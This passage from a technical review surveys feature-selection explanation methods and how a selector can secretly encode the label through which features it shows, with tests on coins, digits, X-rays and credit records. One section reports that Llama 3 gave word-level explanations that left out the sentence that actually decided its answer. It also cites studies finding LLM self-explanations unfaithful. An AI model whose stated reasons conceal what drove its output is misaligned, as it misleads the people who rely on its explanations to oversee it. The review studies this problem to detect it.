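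For the hospital model, the classifier would receive the troponin, creatinine and lactate values of all patients, including those for whom the screen showed something else. If knowing who died helps predict which patients the selector chose these three values for, the selection encodes. To test whether the selection encodes the model's own estimate, developers can use the model's output as the label instead of the real outcome.

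Puli and colleagues also describe a version that uses a generative model to fill in the rest of the record from the kept values and a label. Developers run the selector on the completed records and count how often it makes the same selection. This avoids training a new classifier for every selector, but the generative model has to produce realistic records.

Errors in either estimate can mislead. At α = 20, overestimating ENCODE-METER by 0.01 nats lowers a selection's score by 0.2 points, which is more than the 0.12-point gap between the non-encoding selection in the coin example and the one that hides the switch. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a large α lowers the scores of non-encoding selections because of such errors, while a small α fails to screen out some encoding selections. They report that α = 20 ranked the selections they knew to be encoding below those they knew were not.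 A developer with an unfamiliar selector has no such known cases, though planted data could provide them.

### Tests on coins and pictures

Puli and colleagues first tested the scores on the five coins and on a version in which all inputs except the switch are continuous. The evaluator's score was about −0.4 for hiding the switch and −0.6 for always showing the same input, close to the exact values above. STRIPE-X was below −0.69 for all three kinds of encoding in both versions.

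Their image test used the cat and dog pictures. Each image had four patches: two showed a colour, and two showed an animal. If the colour was blue, the label came from the upper animal, and if it was red, from the lower one. The scores come from 10,000 test images:

| What the selector shows | Evaluator score | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal in use | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
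| The animal in use (hidden switch) | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best fits the likely label | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One colour patch for dogs, the other for cats | −0.69 | −5.95 |

STRIPE-X again ranks every encoding selection last, but the result for the hidden switch is close. The hidden switch's penalty of 0.46 corresponds to an estimated ENCODE-METER of 0.023 nats. If both colours and both animals are equally common, the exact value is about 0.22 nats, so the networks detected only about a tenth of the encoding. If the estimate had been 0.01 nats lower, the selection would have passed the threshold. The estimate may be so low because the classifier has to recognise the animal and compare it with the label before it can learn anything about the selector's choice.

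Puli and colleagues also applied REAL-X, whose predictor never learns from the selector's masks, and limited it to selecting a single feature or patch. Its selections matched those of the selector that hides the switch on at least 80 per cent of inputs in the simulations and on all of the pictures. STRIPE-X was below −0.69 each time.

This seems to contradict Ellinson and colleagues, who list REAL-X as avoiding leakage and found that it always selected the switch X11 on the artificial benchmark. The difference comes from the limit on how many features can be selected. On the benchmark, REAL-X could select any number of features as long as each was worth its penalty, so it could include the switch. When only one feature is allowed, the highest-scoring selection leaves the switch out. In their simulations, Puli and colleagues searched directly for the highest-scoring selection for each input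 instead of training a selector network, so poor optimisation does not explain the omission.

### Encoding by a language model

REAL-X still trains its selector to score well with a predictor. To look for encoding in explanations from a different source, Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to judge short film reviews and select the words it based its verdict on. They generated 10,000 reviews from a template. One reads "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In others, the second sentence is instead an instruction to swap the two adjectives, so a reader needs the second sentence to know which adjective describes the film.

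For the review above, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In over 70 per cent of the data, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

On the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 reviews, the evaluator's score was −0.50 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114 nats. STRIPE-X was therefore −2.78, far below −0.69. Restricting the test to five masks avoided the dilution of the measure that many masks would have caused.

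Nobody had trained Llama 3 jointly with a predictor that used its selections, so joint training cannot be the only cause of encoding. Puli and colleagues also construct an attention model that predicts as well as possible, but its largest attention weights are always on the input in use and never on the switch. Any explanation that picks out the most relevant features after a decision can omit the switch in this way, because the switch has already determined which input is used.

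The prompt may have contributed to the result, because its instructions were to list "as few words as possible" but also all the words that the model had looked at. The first instruction works much like a penalty on the number of features, and the model may have prioritized it. But the prompt also included worked examples whose reasoning began with the second sentence, which showed Llama 3 why that sentence mattered. The experiment covers one model, one prompt and one template, so it is better evidence that such encoding occurs than of how common it is.

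Language models usually explain themselves in free text, so a definition based on masks does not apply to their explanations. Two of the same researchers have since extended the approach. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. The model explains its answer, writes other inputs that would fit the explanation, and then answers those. If the explanation is sufficient, the new answers should be distributed like the original one. They generally were not, and sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

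Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the same explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the explanation fixes the output. This matters for selectors too. In the coin example, if c were 1 in 99 per cent of cases, a = 1 alone would justify a probability of almost 90 per cent, and hiding c would conceal very little. Similarly, a hospital whose patients mostly have abnormal troponin could find hardly any encoding in a selector that encodes heavily elsewhere.

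Other recent results on language models are mixed. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to name their top three factors from a fixed list, then changed the inputs to measure each factor's influence, partly by how often the output stayed the same when only that factor remained. The three factors the models named did not reliably match the three strongest. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model it tested, the model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior on related inputs. The best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

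These findings are compatible because an explanation can help with prediction and still leave out something important. In the coin example, seeing the coin in use raises a reader's chance of guessing the label from 50 to 90 per cent, even though the reader never learns that c exists.

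## Keeping the predictor from adapting to the selector

If a selector picks height when a patient has pneumonia and hair colour when a patient has a cold, the predictor can be accurate only because it has learned which diagnosis each choice signals. It cannot learn this code from the selector if it is never trained on the selector's masks. REAL-X tries to prevent the predictor from learning such a code by training it on random masks, and ProtoGate tries to do so by using a predictor with no weights to train.

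### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X together with their evaluator, EVAL-X. As in INVASE, the selector makes a separate yes-or-no draw for each feature. The difference is that selector and predictor no longer share an objective. Training adjusts the predictor's weights θ to maximise

E [ log q(y | m(x, r); θ) ]

where r is a mask from coin flips, one flip per feature. It adjusts the selector's weights to maximise

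E [ log q(y | m(x, s); θ) − λ‖s‖₀ ]

where s is a mask that the selector draws for x, and ‖s‖₀ is the number of features it keeps. This looks like the joint objective from the first section, but the selector's masks no longer influence θ. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a small batch of cases.
2. For each case, draw a random mask r and a mask s from the selector.
3. Update the predictor on the cases masked with r.
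4. Update the selector on the cases masked with s. The predictor scores these cases, but its weights stay the same.

The selector's masks either keep or drop each feature entirely, so REAL-X has to estimate the selector's gradient. It uses REBAR, a score-function estimator that reduces noise by subtracting a correction computed from a smoothed version of the mask. BASE-X, the joint model that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, mimics this procedure, so differences between the two should come mainly from how the predictor learns. Developers can also finish training the predictor before starting on the selector, which worked about equally well.

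On digits, this removes the benefit of the one-pixel code. Like the evaluator, the predictor cannot learn to treat the presence of a pixel as a signal. If it receives only an uninformative pixel near the edge, it should give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10 per cent, which is a log-likelihood of −2.3. With a jointly trained predictor that had learned the code, the same mask would score 0. The selector can now improve its score only by choosing pixels whose brightness is evidence of which digit is shown.

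The selector's objective also rewards keeping a switch. In the earlier Syn4 case with a negative X11, adding X11 to X1 and X2 raises an ideal predictor's expected log-likelihood by about 0.13, more than the λ of 0.05 that Jethani and colleagues used on this dataset.

### Results on artificial data, digits and X-rays

Besides showing X11 in 100 per cent of cases on all three datasets with a switch, REAL-X found more of the relevant features overall than BASE-X, but it also selected more irrelevant ones:

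| Dataset | True positives, REAL-X | True positives, BASE-X | False discoveries, REAL-X | False discoveries, BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 98.4% | 84.7% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| Syn5 | 96.7% | 75.6% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Syn6 | 93.5% | 83.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Jethani and colleagues attribute the extra false discoveries to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. A shortage of data probably contributes too. When Ellinson and colleagues trained REAL-X on 10,000 cases, its false discovery rates on the same datasets were 15, 9 and 4 per cent. With a million cases they were 4, 1 and 6 per cent, though these figures come from single runs with a lower penalty. Showing a doctor an irrelevant lab value is a nuisance, but it is less misleading than leaving out a switch.

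On handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent with its own predictor to 86.7 per cent under the evaluator, whereas BASE-X's fell by almost 36 points. On the chest X-rays, REAL-X's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 70.3 per cent, and L2X's fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent. With 300 test images, the 16-point gap between their evaluator scores is far too large to be chance.

Ellinson and colleagues trained several methods to tell threes from eights and marked the four most important patches in each image. REAL-X consistently marked the arcs on the left, which an eight has and a three lacks. INVASE's patches varied less from image to image, even though its accuracy was also above 99 per cent.

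The two radiologists received the four models' selections on 50 X-rays in random order and ranked them on whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. They could give ties. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is the best, so it was first or joint first in at least 92 per cent of the rankings. BASE-X was a distant second.

This is good evidence that the selections contain what a doctor would look for. The radiologists, like the evaluator, had no chance to learn a code. It is weaker evidence about how REAL-X reaches its predictions, because a selection that covers the outline of the heart will rank highly even if the predictor doesn't measure the heart as a radiologist would.

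### What the selector can still exploit

On the digits, the scores of REAL-X's predictor and the evaluator differed by 7.1 points, even though both networks learn from the same kind of random masks. This is probably because the selector trains against one particular network, including that network's mistakes. Suppose the predictor happens to lean towards "seven" whenever it receives a few particular dark pixels. The selector cannot strengthen this tendency, but it can learn to show those pixels for sevens. An evaluator with different random starting weights will share only some of the tendency, so its score will be lower.

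Separately trained networks often make similar mistakes, so the fall may understate the problem. Developers who use REAL-X should still have a separate evaluator, preferably with a different architecture, because the accuracy of REAL-X's own predictor is not an independent check.

Limiting the number of features creates a separate problem that would remain even with a perfect predictor. The random masks ensure that the predictor weighs each kept value correctly as evidence, but they don't restrict how the selector chooses which values to keep. If the limit is too low, the selector can do best by hiding the switch, as in the three-coin example.

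Requiring exactly three lab values per patient could therefore cause problems for the hospital. If a patient needs four, REAL-X would drop the one whose removal harms the prediction least, which could easily be the troponin result that made the other three relevant. The risk estimate would at least become less certain. A jointly trained model would avoid this by inferring the troponin result from the mask.

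### The cost of a predictor for every subset

REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible mask, whereas a jointly trained predictor only has to handle the masks its selector produces. Ellinson and colleagues list this as one of two challenges of training the predictor separately, the other being that the full model is not differentiable from end to end. They also found that REAL-X predicted best when the penalty was low and most features were available, and its accuracy fell quickly as the penalty rose. They suggest that very sparse inputs are too unlike the inputs the predictor was trained on, which had about half their features.

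The test with 89 added noise features supports this. Only two of the 100 features are relevant on Syn1, but a random mask keeps about 50. REAL-X's median F1 on Syn1 was 48 per cent, although with eleven features it had found both relevant ones and made few false discoveries. REAL-X still did better than INVASE with ordinary tuning on two of the three datasets with a switch. Its F1 was 68 per cent on each of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, while INVASE reached 53, 63 and 84 per cent.

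The largest losses came on the credit card records, where Ellinson and colleagues generated labels with the six benchmark rules. In this table, AUC stands for the area under the ROC curve:

| Rule | True positives, REAL-X | True positives, INVASE | False discoveries, REAL-X | AUC, REAL-X | AUC, INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 0.641 | 0.601 |
| Syn2 | 49% | 100% | 13% | 0.878 | 0.863 |
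| Syn3 | 63% | 98% | 11% | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Syn4 | 63% | 58% | 35% | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| Syn5 | 79% | 80% | 41% | 0.663 | 0.675 |
| Syn6 | 48% | 73% | 38% | 0.845 | 0.858 |

REAL-X found only 48 to 63 per cent of the relevant features under four of the six rules. The Syn2 result looks the worst, because that rule has no switch and INVASE found all four relevant features. REAL-X kept about two of them but predicted slightly better than INVASE. Bills from neighbouring months are nearly the same, so two of them may contain most of the evidence in all four, and the penalty would then remove the rest. This would not explain the results for Syn3 and Syn6, where REAL-X found fewer relevant features than INVASE and predicted less well.

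Correlation does not seem to undo the main benefit of REAL-X, however. In the test with correlated artificial features, where INVASE's detection rate for X11 varied widely, REAL-X detected X11 in at least 96.7 per cent of cases at every level of correlation. On the California census data, where the switch has three ranges, both methods had an F1 of 83 per cent, though REAL-X missed more relevant features and INVASE selected more irrelevant ones.

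Running time is a smaller concern. Training REAL-X on 10,000 artificial cases and explaining another 10,000 took 76 seconds, compared with 79 minutes for INVASE and 3 seconds for L2X.

Developers could make the predictor's task easier in the same way as the evaluator's, by choosing random masks of a more realistic size. For the hospital's 200 measurements, masks that keep one to twenty values would be more sensible than masks that keep about 100.

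### A predictor without weights

Jiang and colleagues accept that REAL-X avoids co-adaptation but object that it explains a finished predictor rather than one that makes use of the selected features. This objection is only partly fair, because REAL-X's predictor receives only the selected features when it makes a prediction, even though it does not learn from them. Still, a predictor that must handle random subsets is unlikely to be the most accurate one for the subsets that matter, especially when it has only a hundred patients to learn from.

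Their method, ProtoGate, keeps the selector and replaces the predictor with a nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a new case by looking up similar cases with known labels. It handles a patient as follows:

1. A gating network reads the record. A penalty on the weights of its first layer pushes many of them to zero, so that the network ignores some features for all patients.
2. The later layers output a gate between 0 and 1 for every feature. A feature counts as selected if its gate is above 0.
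3. ProtoGate multiplies each feature by its gate, so a hidden feature becomes 0.
4. It measures the Euclidean distance between the result and the stored training cases, which have gone through the same gating network.
5. The majority label among the K nearest stored cases is the prediction. Jiang and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 5.

A doctor can look at those K patients as well as the selected features. An explanation such as "This patient resembles these three, and all three had cancer" is easier to grasp than a list of several hundred genes.

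The training loss for one case is

K − Σₙ P(the n-th nearest case has the same label) + λ_global ‖W₁‖₁ + λ_local Σ_d P(gate d is open)

The first sum runs over the K nearest cases, so the first two terms together give the expected number of neighbours with the wrong label. If K is 3 and the neighbours have the right label with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, these two terms come to 0.6. ‖W₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer. The last term penalises the expected number of selected features.

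Ordinary sorting gives no gradient, because a tiny change in distance usually doesn't change the order. During training, ProtoGate therefore uses NeuralSort, a smooth substitute that gives each stored case a probability of being the nearest, the second nearest and so on. It also adds random noise to the gates and draws the stored cases from the same small batch as the case being predicted. After training, it removes the noise, uses ordinary sorting and stores the whole training set. Training changes only the gating network's weights.

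### Accuracy and fidelity on small datasets

Jiang and colleagues compared ProtoGate with 16 other methods on seven biomedical datasets, with 62 to 200 patients and 2,000 to 5,966 features each. ProtoGate had the best average rank for accuracy, 2.00, while REAL-X's was 5.86. An ordinary neural network that used every feature came second at 3.86 and beat ProtoGate on three of the seven.

The ranks make the difference between ProtoGate and REAL-X look larger than it is. ProtoGate had the higher balanced accuracy on every dataset, by 7.2 points on colon cancer but by less than half a point on three others. Its average lead was 2.2 points, while accuracy on a single dataset typically varied by 3 to 12 points between runs. ProtoGate also needed many features, from 76 per patient on one dataset to 469 on another. Even 469 is a small share of several thousand genes, but it is too many measurements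 for a person to check by eye.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour rule with a trainable network, accuracy fell on all seven datasets, by 1.5 points on prostate cancer and by 23.6 on lung cancer. The rule evidently suits data with so few patients. But the comparison provides little evidence about co-adaptation, because it measures only accuracy.

They tested for that on three artificial datasets, using the rank-difference test described earlier. ProtoGate's results were:

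| Dataset | F1 of selection | Balanced accuracy | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 0.29 | 58.7% | −1 |
| Syn2 | 0.29 | 60.7% | 0 |
| Syn3 | 0.17 | 56.2% | 0 |

ProtoGate was the only jointly designed selector that never ranked better in accuracy than in selection on any of the three datasets. Jiang and colleagues conclude that its selections are faithful. But an F1 of 0.29 is low in absolute terms, even if it was the highest on the first two datasets. On Syn1, keeping all 100 features would give an F1 of 0.08 to 0.10, about a third of ProtoGate's score. The weaker result on Syn3 was expected, because the label there depends partly on the absolute value of a feature. Values of −2 and 2 therefore have the same effect on the label but are far apart under a nearest-neighbour rule.

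Jiang and colleagues also trained simpler classifiers on ProtoGate's masked data. On a scale where 0 is the worst method and 100 the best, the average accuracy of a support vector machine rose from 44 to 71, and that of a plain nearest-neighbour classifier from 35 to 79. They take this as a sign that the features are informative. But in any test that retrains on the selector's own masks, the new classifier can learn a code from them too.

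### A code that nearest neighbours can read

Jiang and colleagues argue that a predictor without trainable weights cannot adapt to the selector, "eliminating the possibility of co-adaptation". Elsewhere they say only that ProtoGate mitigates the problem, which is more accurate. A nearest-neighbour rule's predictions depend on its stored cases, and the selector masks those cases too, so every update to the selector changes both the stored cases and the predictions.

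A simple calculation shows that this is enough for a perfect code. Take two noise features whose values lie between 1 and 2 and have nothing to do with the label. The selector reads the rest of the record, works out the class, keeps only the first noise feature for class A and keeps only the second for class B. Hidden features are 0, so the predictor receives points of these two kinds:

- Class A: (u, 0), with u between 1 and 2
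- Class B: (0, v), with v between 1 and 2

Two cases of the same class differ in only one value, so they are at most 1 apart. The distance between a case of class A and a case of class B is √(u² + v²), which is at least √2 ≈ 1.41. Every stored case of the right class is therefore closer than any case of the wrong class. If the store holds at least K cases of each class, all K neighbours have the right label, so the prediction is correct.

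Here the class information comes entirely from the masks. Shuffling the values of u among the patients of class A, or replacing them with new random numbers between 1 and 2, would not change any prediction. The code is also close to ideal for ProtoGate's loss, because all the neighbours match and only one gate is open per patient. A support vector machine trained on these points would separate the classes perfectly with a straight line, so the two noise features would appear highly informative in the test with simpler classifiers.

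The values in this example could not occur in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, who rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the code still works after rescaling. If each noise feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, a class A case is at distance 0 from class A cases with the same kept value and 1.41 from the nearest class B case. With normally distributed noise, errors occur only when the kept value is close to 0, where it looks like a hidden value. With K = 3 and 100 stored cases per class, the predictor misclassifies about 1 per cent of new cases.

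Gates between 0 and 1 also let the selector encode the class without changing which features it selects. Suppose that the selector keeps the same feature x, again between 1 and 2, for every patient. It sets the gate to 1/x for class A and to 0.5/x for class B, so the predictor receives exactly 1 for class A and exactly 0.5 for class B. A user would see the same feature selected each time, and a measure of encoding that considers only the choice of features would be zero. The noise on the gates makes such precise gate values hard to learn during training, but it does much less to prevent the selector from encoding the class through which gates are open or closed.

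One published result suggests that a selector can, in practice, have room to encode information in its choice of features. On the "toxicity" dataset, the first layer of ProtoGate's gating network had dropped 89 per cent of the features that ProtoGate selected, so the network chose them without reading their values. This is harmless if it chooses them for every patient, but if the choice varies between patients, the variation must come from other features, which the doctor may never see.

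None of this proves that trained ProtoGate models encode the class in their masks. To do so, the selector must first infer the class, which is difficult with 200 patients and thousands of genes. On the lung cancer data, the masks also looked fairly similar across patients, and a mask that barely varies can carry little information. But the prediction loss rewards the selector for making cases of the same class similar, whether through the values it keeps or the positions it blanks out. The predictor's lack of trainable weights therefore does not prevent the problem, though small datasets and careful penalties may limit it.

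Developers can check a trained model by shuffling each feature's values among the patients for whom it was selected, while leaving the masks unchanged. If accuracy barely changes, the values hardly matter to the predictor. Developers could also repair the design by applying the new patient's mask to all the stored patients before measuring distances. In the example with two noise features, a patient of class A would then be compared with everyone on the first feature alone, and the neighbours would come equally from both classes.

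This takes little computation with a few hundred stored patient records, although the selector would have to train under the same rule to do well. The neighbours' labels would then roughly estimate p(y | x_S), which REAL-X's predictor learns from random masks. A limit on the number of features could still lead such a model to use a switch feature without selecting it, as it can with REAL-X.

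## Filling in hidden features instead of blanking them

Some developers keep ordinary joint training but change what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. Most of the codes described so far rely on fixed blanks, such as a troponin of exactly 0, that reveal which features are hidden.

Suppose that the hospital model instead fills the gap with the troponin value of another patient, picked at random. The number looks like any other troponin result, so the predictor cannot simply read off the mask. (Noise injection in text models relies on a similar idea.)

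Filling in hidden features also encourages the selector to show a switch feature. On Syn4, if hidden features are blanked, a selector that shows only X1 and X2 reveals the sign of the switch feature, X11, through the pattern of blanks. If random values replace the blanks, the predictor receives eleven ordinary-looking numbers and needs X11 to determine which of them to use.

### Mixing real and random values

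Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues propose, handles each case as follows:

1. The selector reads the record and gives each feature j a mask value m_j between 0 and 1.
2. For each feature, the method draws a replacement value r_j from the values of that feature in the training data. It draws every feature separately, so the replacements can come from different cases.
3. The predictor receives z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) r_j for every feature.
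4. A feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

If a patient's troponin is 2.0 on a standardised scale and the replacement value is −0.5, a mask value of 0.9 gives 1.75 and a mask value of 0.1 gives −0.25. The input therefore changes smoothly with the mask, and gradients can flow from the prediction error to the selector. Hide&Seek does not need INVASE's noisy score-function gradient or REAL-X's REBAR estimator.

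The training loss is the usual prediction error plus λ_t/d times the sum of the mask values, where d is the number of features. The penalty grows with each pass through the data:

λ_t = (t/T)² λ_max

Here t is the current pass and T the total number of passes. On the benchmark, T is 500 and λ_max is 0.3. Fully keeping one of the eleven features adds a penalty of about 0.007 halfway through training and 0.027 at the end. The predictor can thus learn from nearly complete records before the penalty makes the selector hide any features. This should also help against interlocking, because the predictor can use features that an early, poor selection would have hidden.

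Feature selection depended heavily on how fast the penalty grew. Averaged over the six benchmark datasets, the F1 score for feature selection was 97 per cent when the penalty grew quadratically with t, 83 per cent when it grew linearly and 44 per cent when it grew with the square root of t. Growth steeper than quadratic made little difference.

### Results on planted features

Hide&Seek's median detection rate for X11 was 100 per cent over 20 runs on each benchmark dataset with a switch, the same as REAL-X's. It also found at least 97 per cent of the relevant features on all six datasets, and at most 4 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant. When Ellinson and colleagues made the features correlated, its detection rate for X11 never fell below 99.4 per cent.

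Training Hide&Seek and explaining 10,000 cases took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Some of this difference comes from network size, since Hide&Seek had about 3,000 parameters, REAL-X 57,000 and INVASE 100,000. INVASE also trained for 10,000 passes instead of 500.

Hide&Seek also differs from INVASE in its continuous masks, network size and growing penalty, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the random values. Its detection of X11, the switch feature, is still fairly good evidence that the random values help. INVASE found almost every other relevant feature, so poor optimisation in general does not explain why it missed X11.

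The credit card records with planted labels are a harder test. The table gives F1 scores for the selections, and Hide&Seek's false discovery rate:

| Rule | Hide&Seek, F1 | INVASE, F1 | REAL-X, F1 | Hide&Seek, false discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99% | 100% | 86% | 1% |
| Syn2 | 67% | 100% | 59% | 26% |
| Syn3 | 100% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Syn4 | 74% | 57% | 62% | 34% |
| Syn5 | 81% | 74% | 66% | 28% |
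| Syn6 | 71% | 62% | 52% | 39% |

Hide&Seek did best under all three rules with a switch, but about a third of the features it selected under those rules were irrelevant. Its true positive rates of 87, 96 and 87 per cent don't measure how often it selected age, the planted switch.

Under the Syn2 rule, INVASE selected exactly the right features, while Hide&Seek missed a third of them. Hide&Seek still predicted better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.885 against 0.863 for INVASE. It had the highest area of the three methods under every rule, so again the best predictor was not always the best at identifying the relevant features. One possible reason is that a partly masked bill is a noisy measurement, and a second, similar bill helps to average out the noise.

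With 89 columns of noise added to the benchmark, Hide&Seek's F1 was 66, 77 and 70 per cent on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. These scores were close to REAL-X's on two of the three, but the Syn6 score was well below INVASE's. Ellinson and colleagues then trained ten copies of Hide&Seek, each on a random 90 per cent of the features, and averaged their masks. This raised its F1 to 73, 79 and 75 per cent and took little computation, since each copy trains in a few seconds.

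Tuning may matter more to a developer than these differences. On the original benchmark, the penalties that gave Hide&Seek its best predictions also tended to give it good selections, which was not true of INVASE. This is a considerable advantage on real data, where nobody can check the selections directly.

### Why random values do not rule out a leak

Ellinson and colleagues also argue that if the filled-in record has the same distribution as a real record, the predictor cannot distinguish the two and leakage "becomes impossible". To achieve this, the method would use masks of exactly 0 or 1 and draw the hidden values from their distribution given the kept values, p(x_hidden | x_S). Multiplying this by p(x_S) gives p(x), the distribution of real records.

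That multiplication is correct if S is fixed in advance. But the selector chooses S based on the record, so the kept values no longer follow p(x_S). The same paper makes this point about knockoffs (artificial copies of features that preserve their correlations) but does not apply it to its own proof.

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose that its values are symmetric around zero and that the selector keeps it only when it is positive. There are no other features to condition on, so an exact conditional draw is simply a draw from the feature's usual distribution:

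| Real value | Selector | Predictor receives | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | keeps it | the real, positive value | 50% |
| Negative | hides it | a random positive value | 25% |
| Negative | hides it | a random negative value | 25% |

The predictor receives a positive value in 75 per cent of cases, although only 50 per cent of real values are positive. A negative value must be a replacement, so the real value was negative. If the predictor receives a positive value, the real value was positive with probability two thirds, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the sign. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, down from 1 bit, so the predictor learns about 0.31 bits. With a blank instead of a random value, it would learn the full bit.

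Random replacements make the leak smaller, and the objective no longer rewards it in the following example. Suppose the label is the sign of the feature. With blanks, keeping only positive values halves the penalty without reducing accuracy, so it always beats keeping every value. With random replacements, keeping only positive values raises the prediction loss from 0 to 0.48 nats. The penalty falls by λ/2, which outweighs the added loss only if λ is above 0.95, and then always hiding the feature is better still, with a prediction loss of 0.69 nats. This probably explains why Hide&Seek shows the switch so reliably, even though the guarantee fails.

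The claim also fails when the filled-in records have exactly the right distribution. Suppose that one lab value determines whether a patient belongs to class A or class B, both equally common, and that a second value is unrelated noise, symmetric around zero. The selector always hides the first value. It keeps the noise value if it is positive and the class is A, or if it is negative and the class is B, and otherwise hides it too. After the hidden values are filled in, the noise value is positive for 75 per cent of class A and 25 per cent of class B. Across both classes, half the noise values are positive, so the filled-in records have the same distribution as real ones. Yet a predictor that guesses the class from the sign of the noise value is right in 75 per cent of cases, even though that value is unrelated to the class in real records.

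With 20 independent noise values and the same rule for each, counting signs gives the right class in about 99 per cent of cases. This code keeps ten features on average, so a penalty on the number of features kept is much larger for it than for showing the one relevant value. The code could become attractive for images, where showing the relevant content may take dozens of pixels.

The guarantee does hold when the probability of each mask depends only on the values it keeps, a condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derived. Filling in the hidden features with exact conditional draws then reproduces the distribution of real records for every mask. However, a selector that meets this condition does not leak even when hidden features are blanked.

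In practice, Hide&Seek draws each feature separately and ignores correlations, which can make replacements recognisable. Suppose the standardised, normally distributed bills for two neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9. The real bills differ by more than 1 about 2.5 per cent of the time, but if one is replaced with a separately drawn value, they do so about 48 per cent of the time. A predictor that compares neighbouring months could often identify which bill was replaced.

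Ellinson and colleagues reply that the predictor would first have to learn how the features go together, which is much harder than learning what a zero means. Their results with correlated features support this, and so does a direct comparison of knockoffs with separate draws. Knockoffs preserve correlations but did no better, and on Syn6 they lowered the true positive rate from 98 to 89 per cent. These tests mainly cover hidden switches, so developers would still need an independent evaluator for other kinds of codes on real data.

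### Drawing several plausible values

Because the replacements for hidden measurements are random, the doctor could get a slightly different risk estimate for the same patient each time the model runs. Senetaire and colleagues avoid most of this variation by averaging the prediction over several masks and replacements. Their framework, LEX, uses multiple imputation, a statistical technique that fills each gap with several plausible values instead of a single best guess.

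The replacements come from a model of how the features vary together. For digits, this is a mixture model, which represents the data as a set of typical patterns. It finds which patterns fit the kept pixels and samples the hidden pixels from one of them. For photographs of faces, the model is a neural network trained to complete partly hidden images.

The features in the artificial datasets with a switch are independent, so Senetaire and colleagues could draw the hidden features from their exact conditional distribution. They fixed the number of selected features at values from two to nine and compared three versions of the model: joint training with zeros for hidden features, REAL-X's separate training with zeros, and joint training with random draws. The version with random draws selected X11 once it was allowed to select the true number of features.

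They also built a more direct test for encoding. Each image shows a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing side by side, in random order, and the label is the digit. The clothing contains no evidence about the label, so Senetaire and colleagues conclude that a model's predictor is using the mask if the model selects pixels from that half. When the models selected about 10 per cent of the pixels, multiple imputation led to fewer selections from the clothing half than either fixed fill did.

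This test can miss a code, because a selector could also encode the digit through the positions it picks within the correct half. In a separate comparison, the accuracy of the original L2X, INVASE and REAL-X designs did not decline as they selected fewer pixels. Senetaire and colleagues interpret this as a sign that all three encode the label.

REAL-X is on that list even though its predictor never learns from the selector's masks, and the selected pixels suggest how this could happen. When the fill value was −1, the selection formed the shape of the digit in both halves of the image, including the half with the clothing. The contrast between kept and filled pixels can form a shape that the predictor may classify as a digit, and random fills blur that shape's outline. Random masks almost never look like digits, so REAL-X's predictor has little opportunity during training to learn to ignore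 such shapes.

No fixed value seems safe for every dataset. Jethani and colleagues recommend one outside the range of the data, so that the predictor can distinguish hidden features from observed ones. On the paired images, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a fill of 3 worked better than 0 for training REAL-X. On S3, however, selection and accuracy were best with fills between −1 and 1 and dropped sharply outside that range.

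Multiple imputation had no advantage on face photographs, where the task was to detect a smile. All versions selected the area around the mouth about equally well and had similar accuracy. But in this experiment Senetaire and colleagues trained the predictor first and kept it fixed while the selector learned, even in the versions they trained jointly in other experiments. The predictor could not learn a code, so we can't conclude much from this result about whether multiple imputation prevents one.

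### Rebuilding the input for an existing classifier

Qin and colleagues want to explain a classifier that already exists and was trained on complete images. Their method, DoRaR (short for "double-sided remove and reconstruct"), adds a step between the masked image and the classifier:

1. The selector keeps a fixed number of small image patches.
2. Each hidden pixel receives a value drawn at random from the same pixel in the training images.
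3. A second network, the generator, turns the result into a complete image.
4. The existing classifier labels this image, and its weights stay the same throughout.
5. Another generator does the same with the patches that the selector did not keep.

Training rewards the selector when the classifier gets the label right from the first image and wrong from the second. The second condition works like the complement predictor for text, which penalises a selector for leaving evidence in the text it did not select.

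The fixed classifier only partly prevents co-adaptation, because both generators learn together with the selector and training rewards them for images that the classifier labels correctly. If the first generator can recognise which patches are real, it can learn to draw a seven whenever the selector keeps a certain corner. Protection against this has to come from the random pixels and the test on the remaining patches. Qin and colleagues concede that in practice some information about the mask will always get through. A perfect fill would hide the mask but might add evidence about the label.

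Their results on MNIST digits, with 49 patches per image, show when the second test is useful:

| Method | Accuracy from 4 patches | Accuracy from the other 45 | Accuracy from 24 patches | Accuracy from the other 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoRaR | 81.3% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 13.0% |
| REAL-X | 80.7% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 72.8% |
| VIBI | 72.0% | 88.0% | 89.6% | 40.1% |

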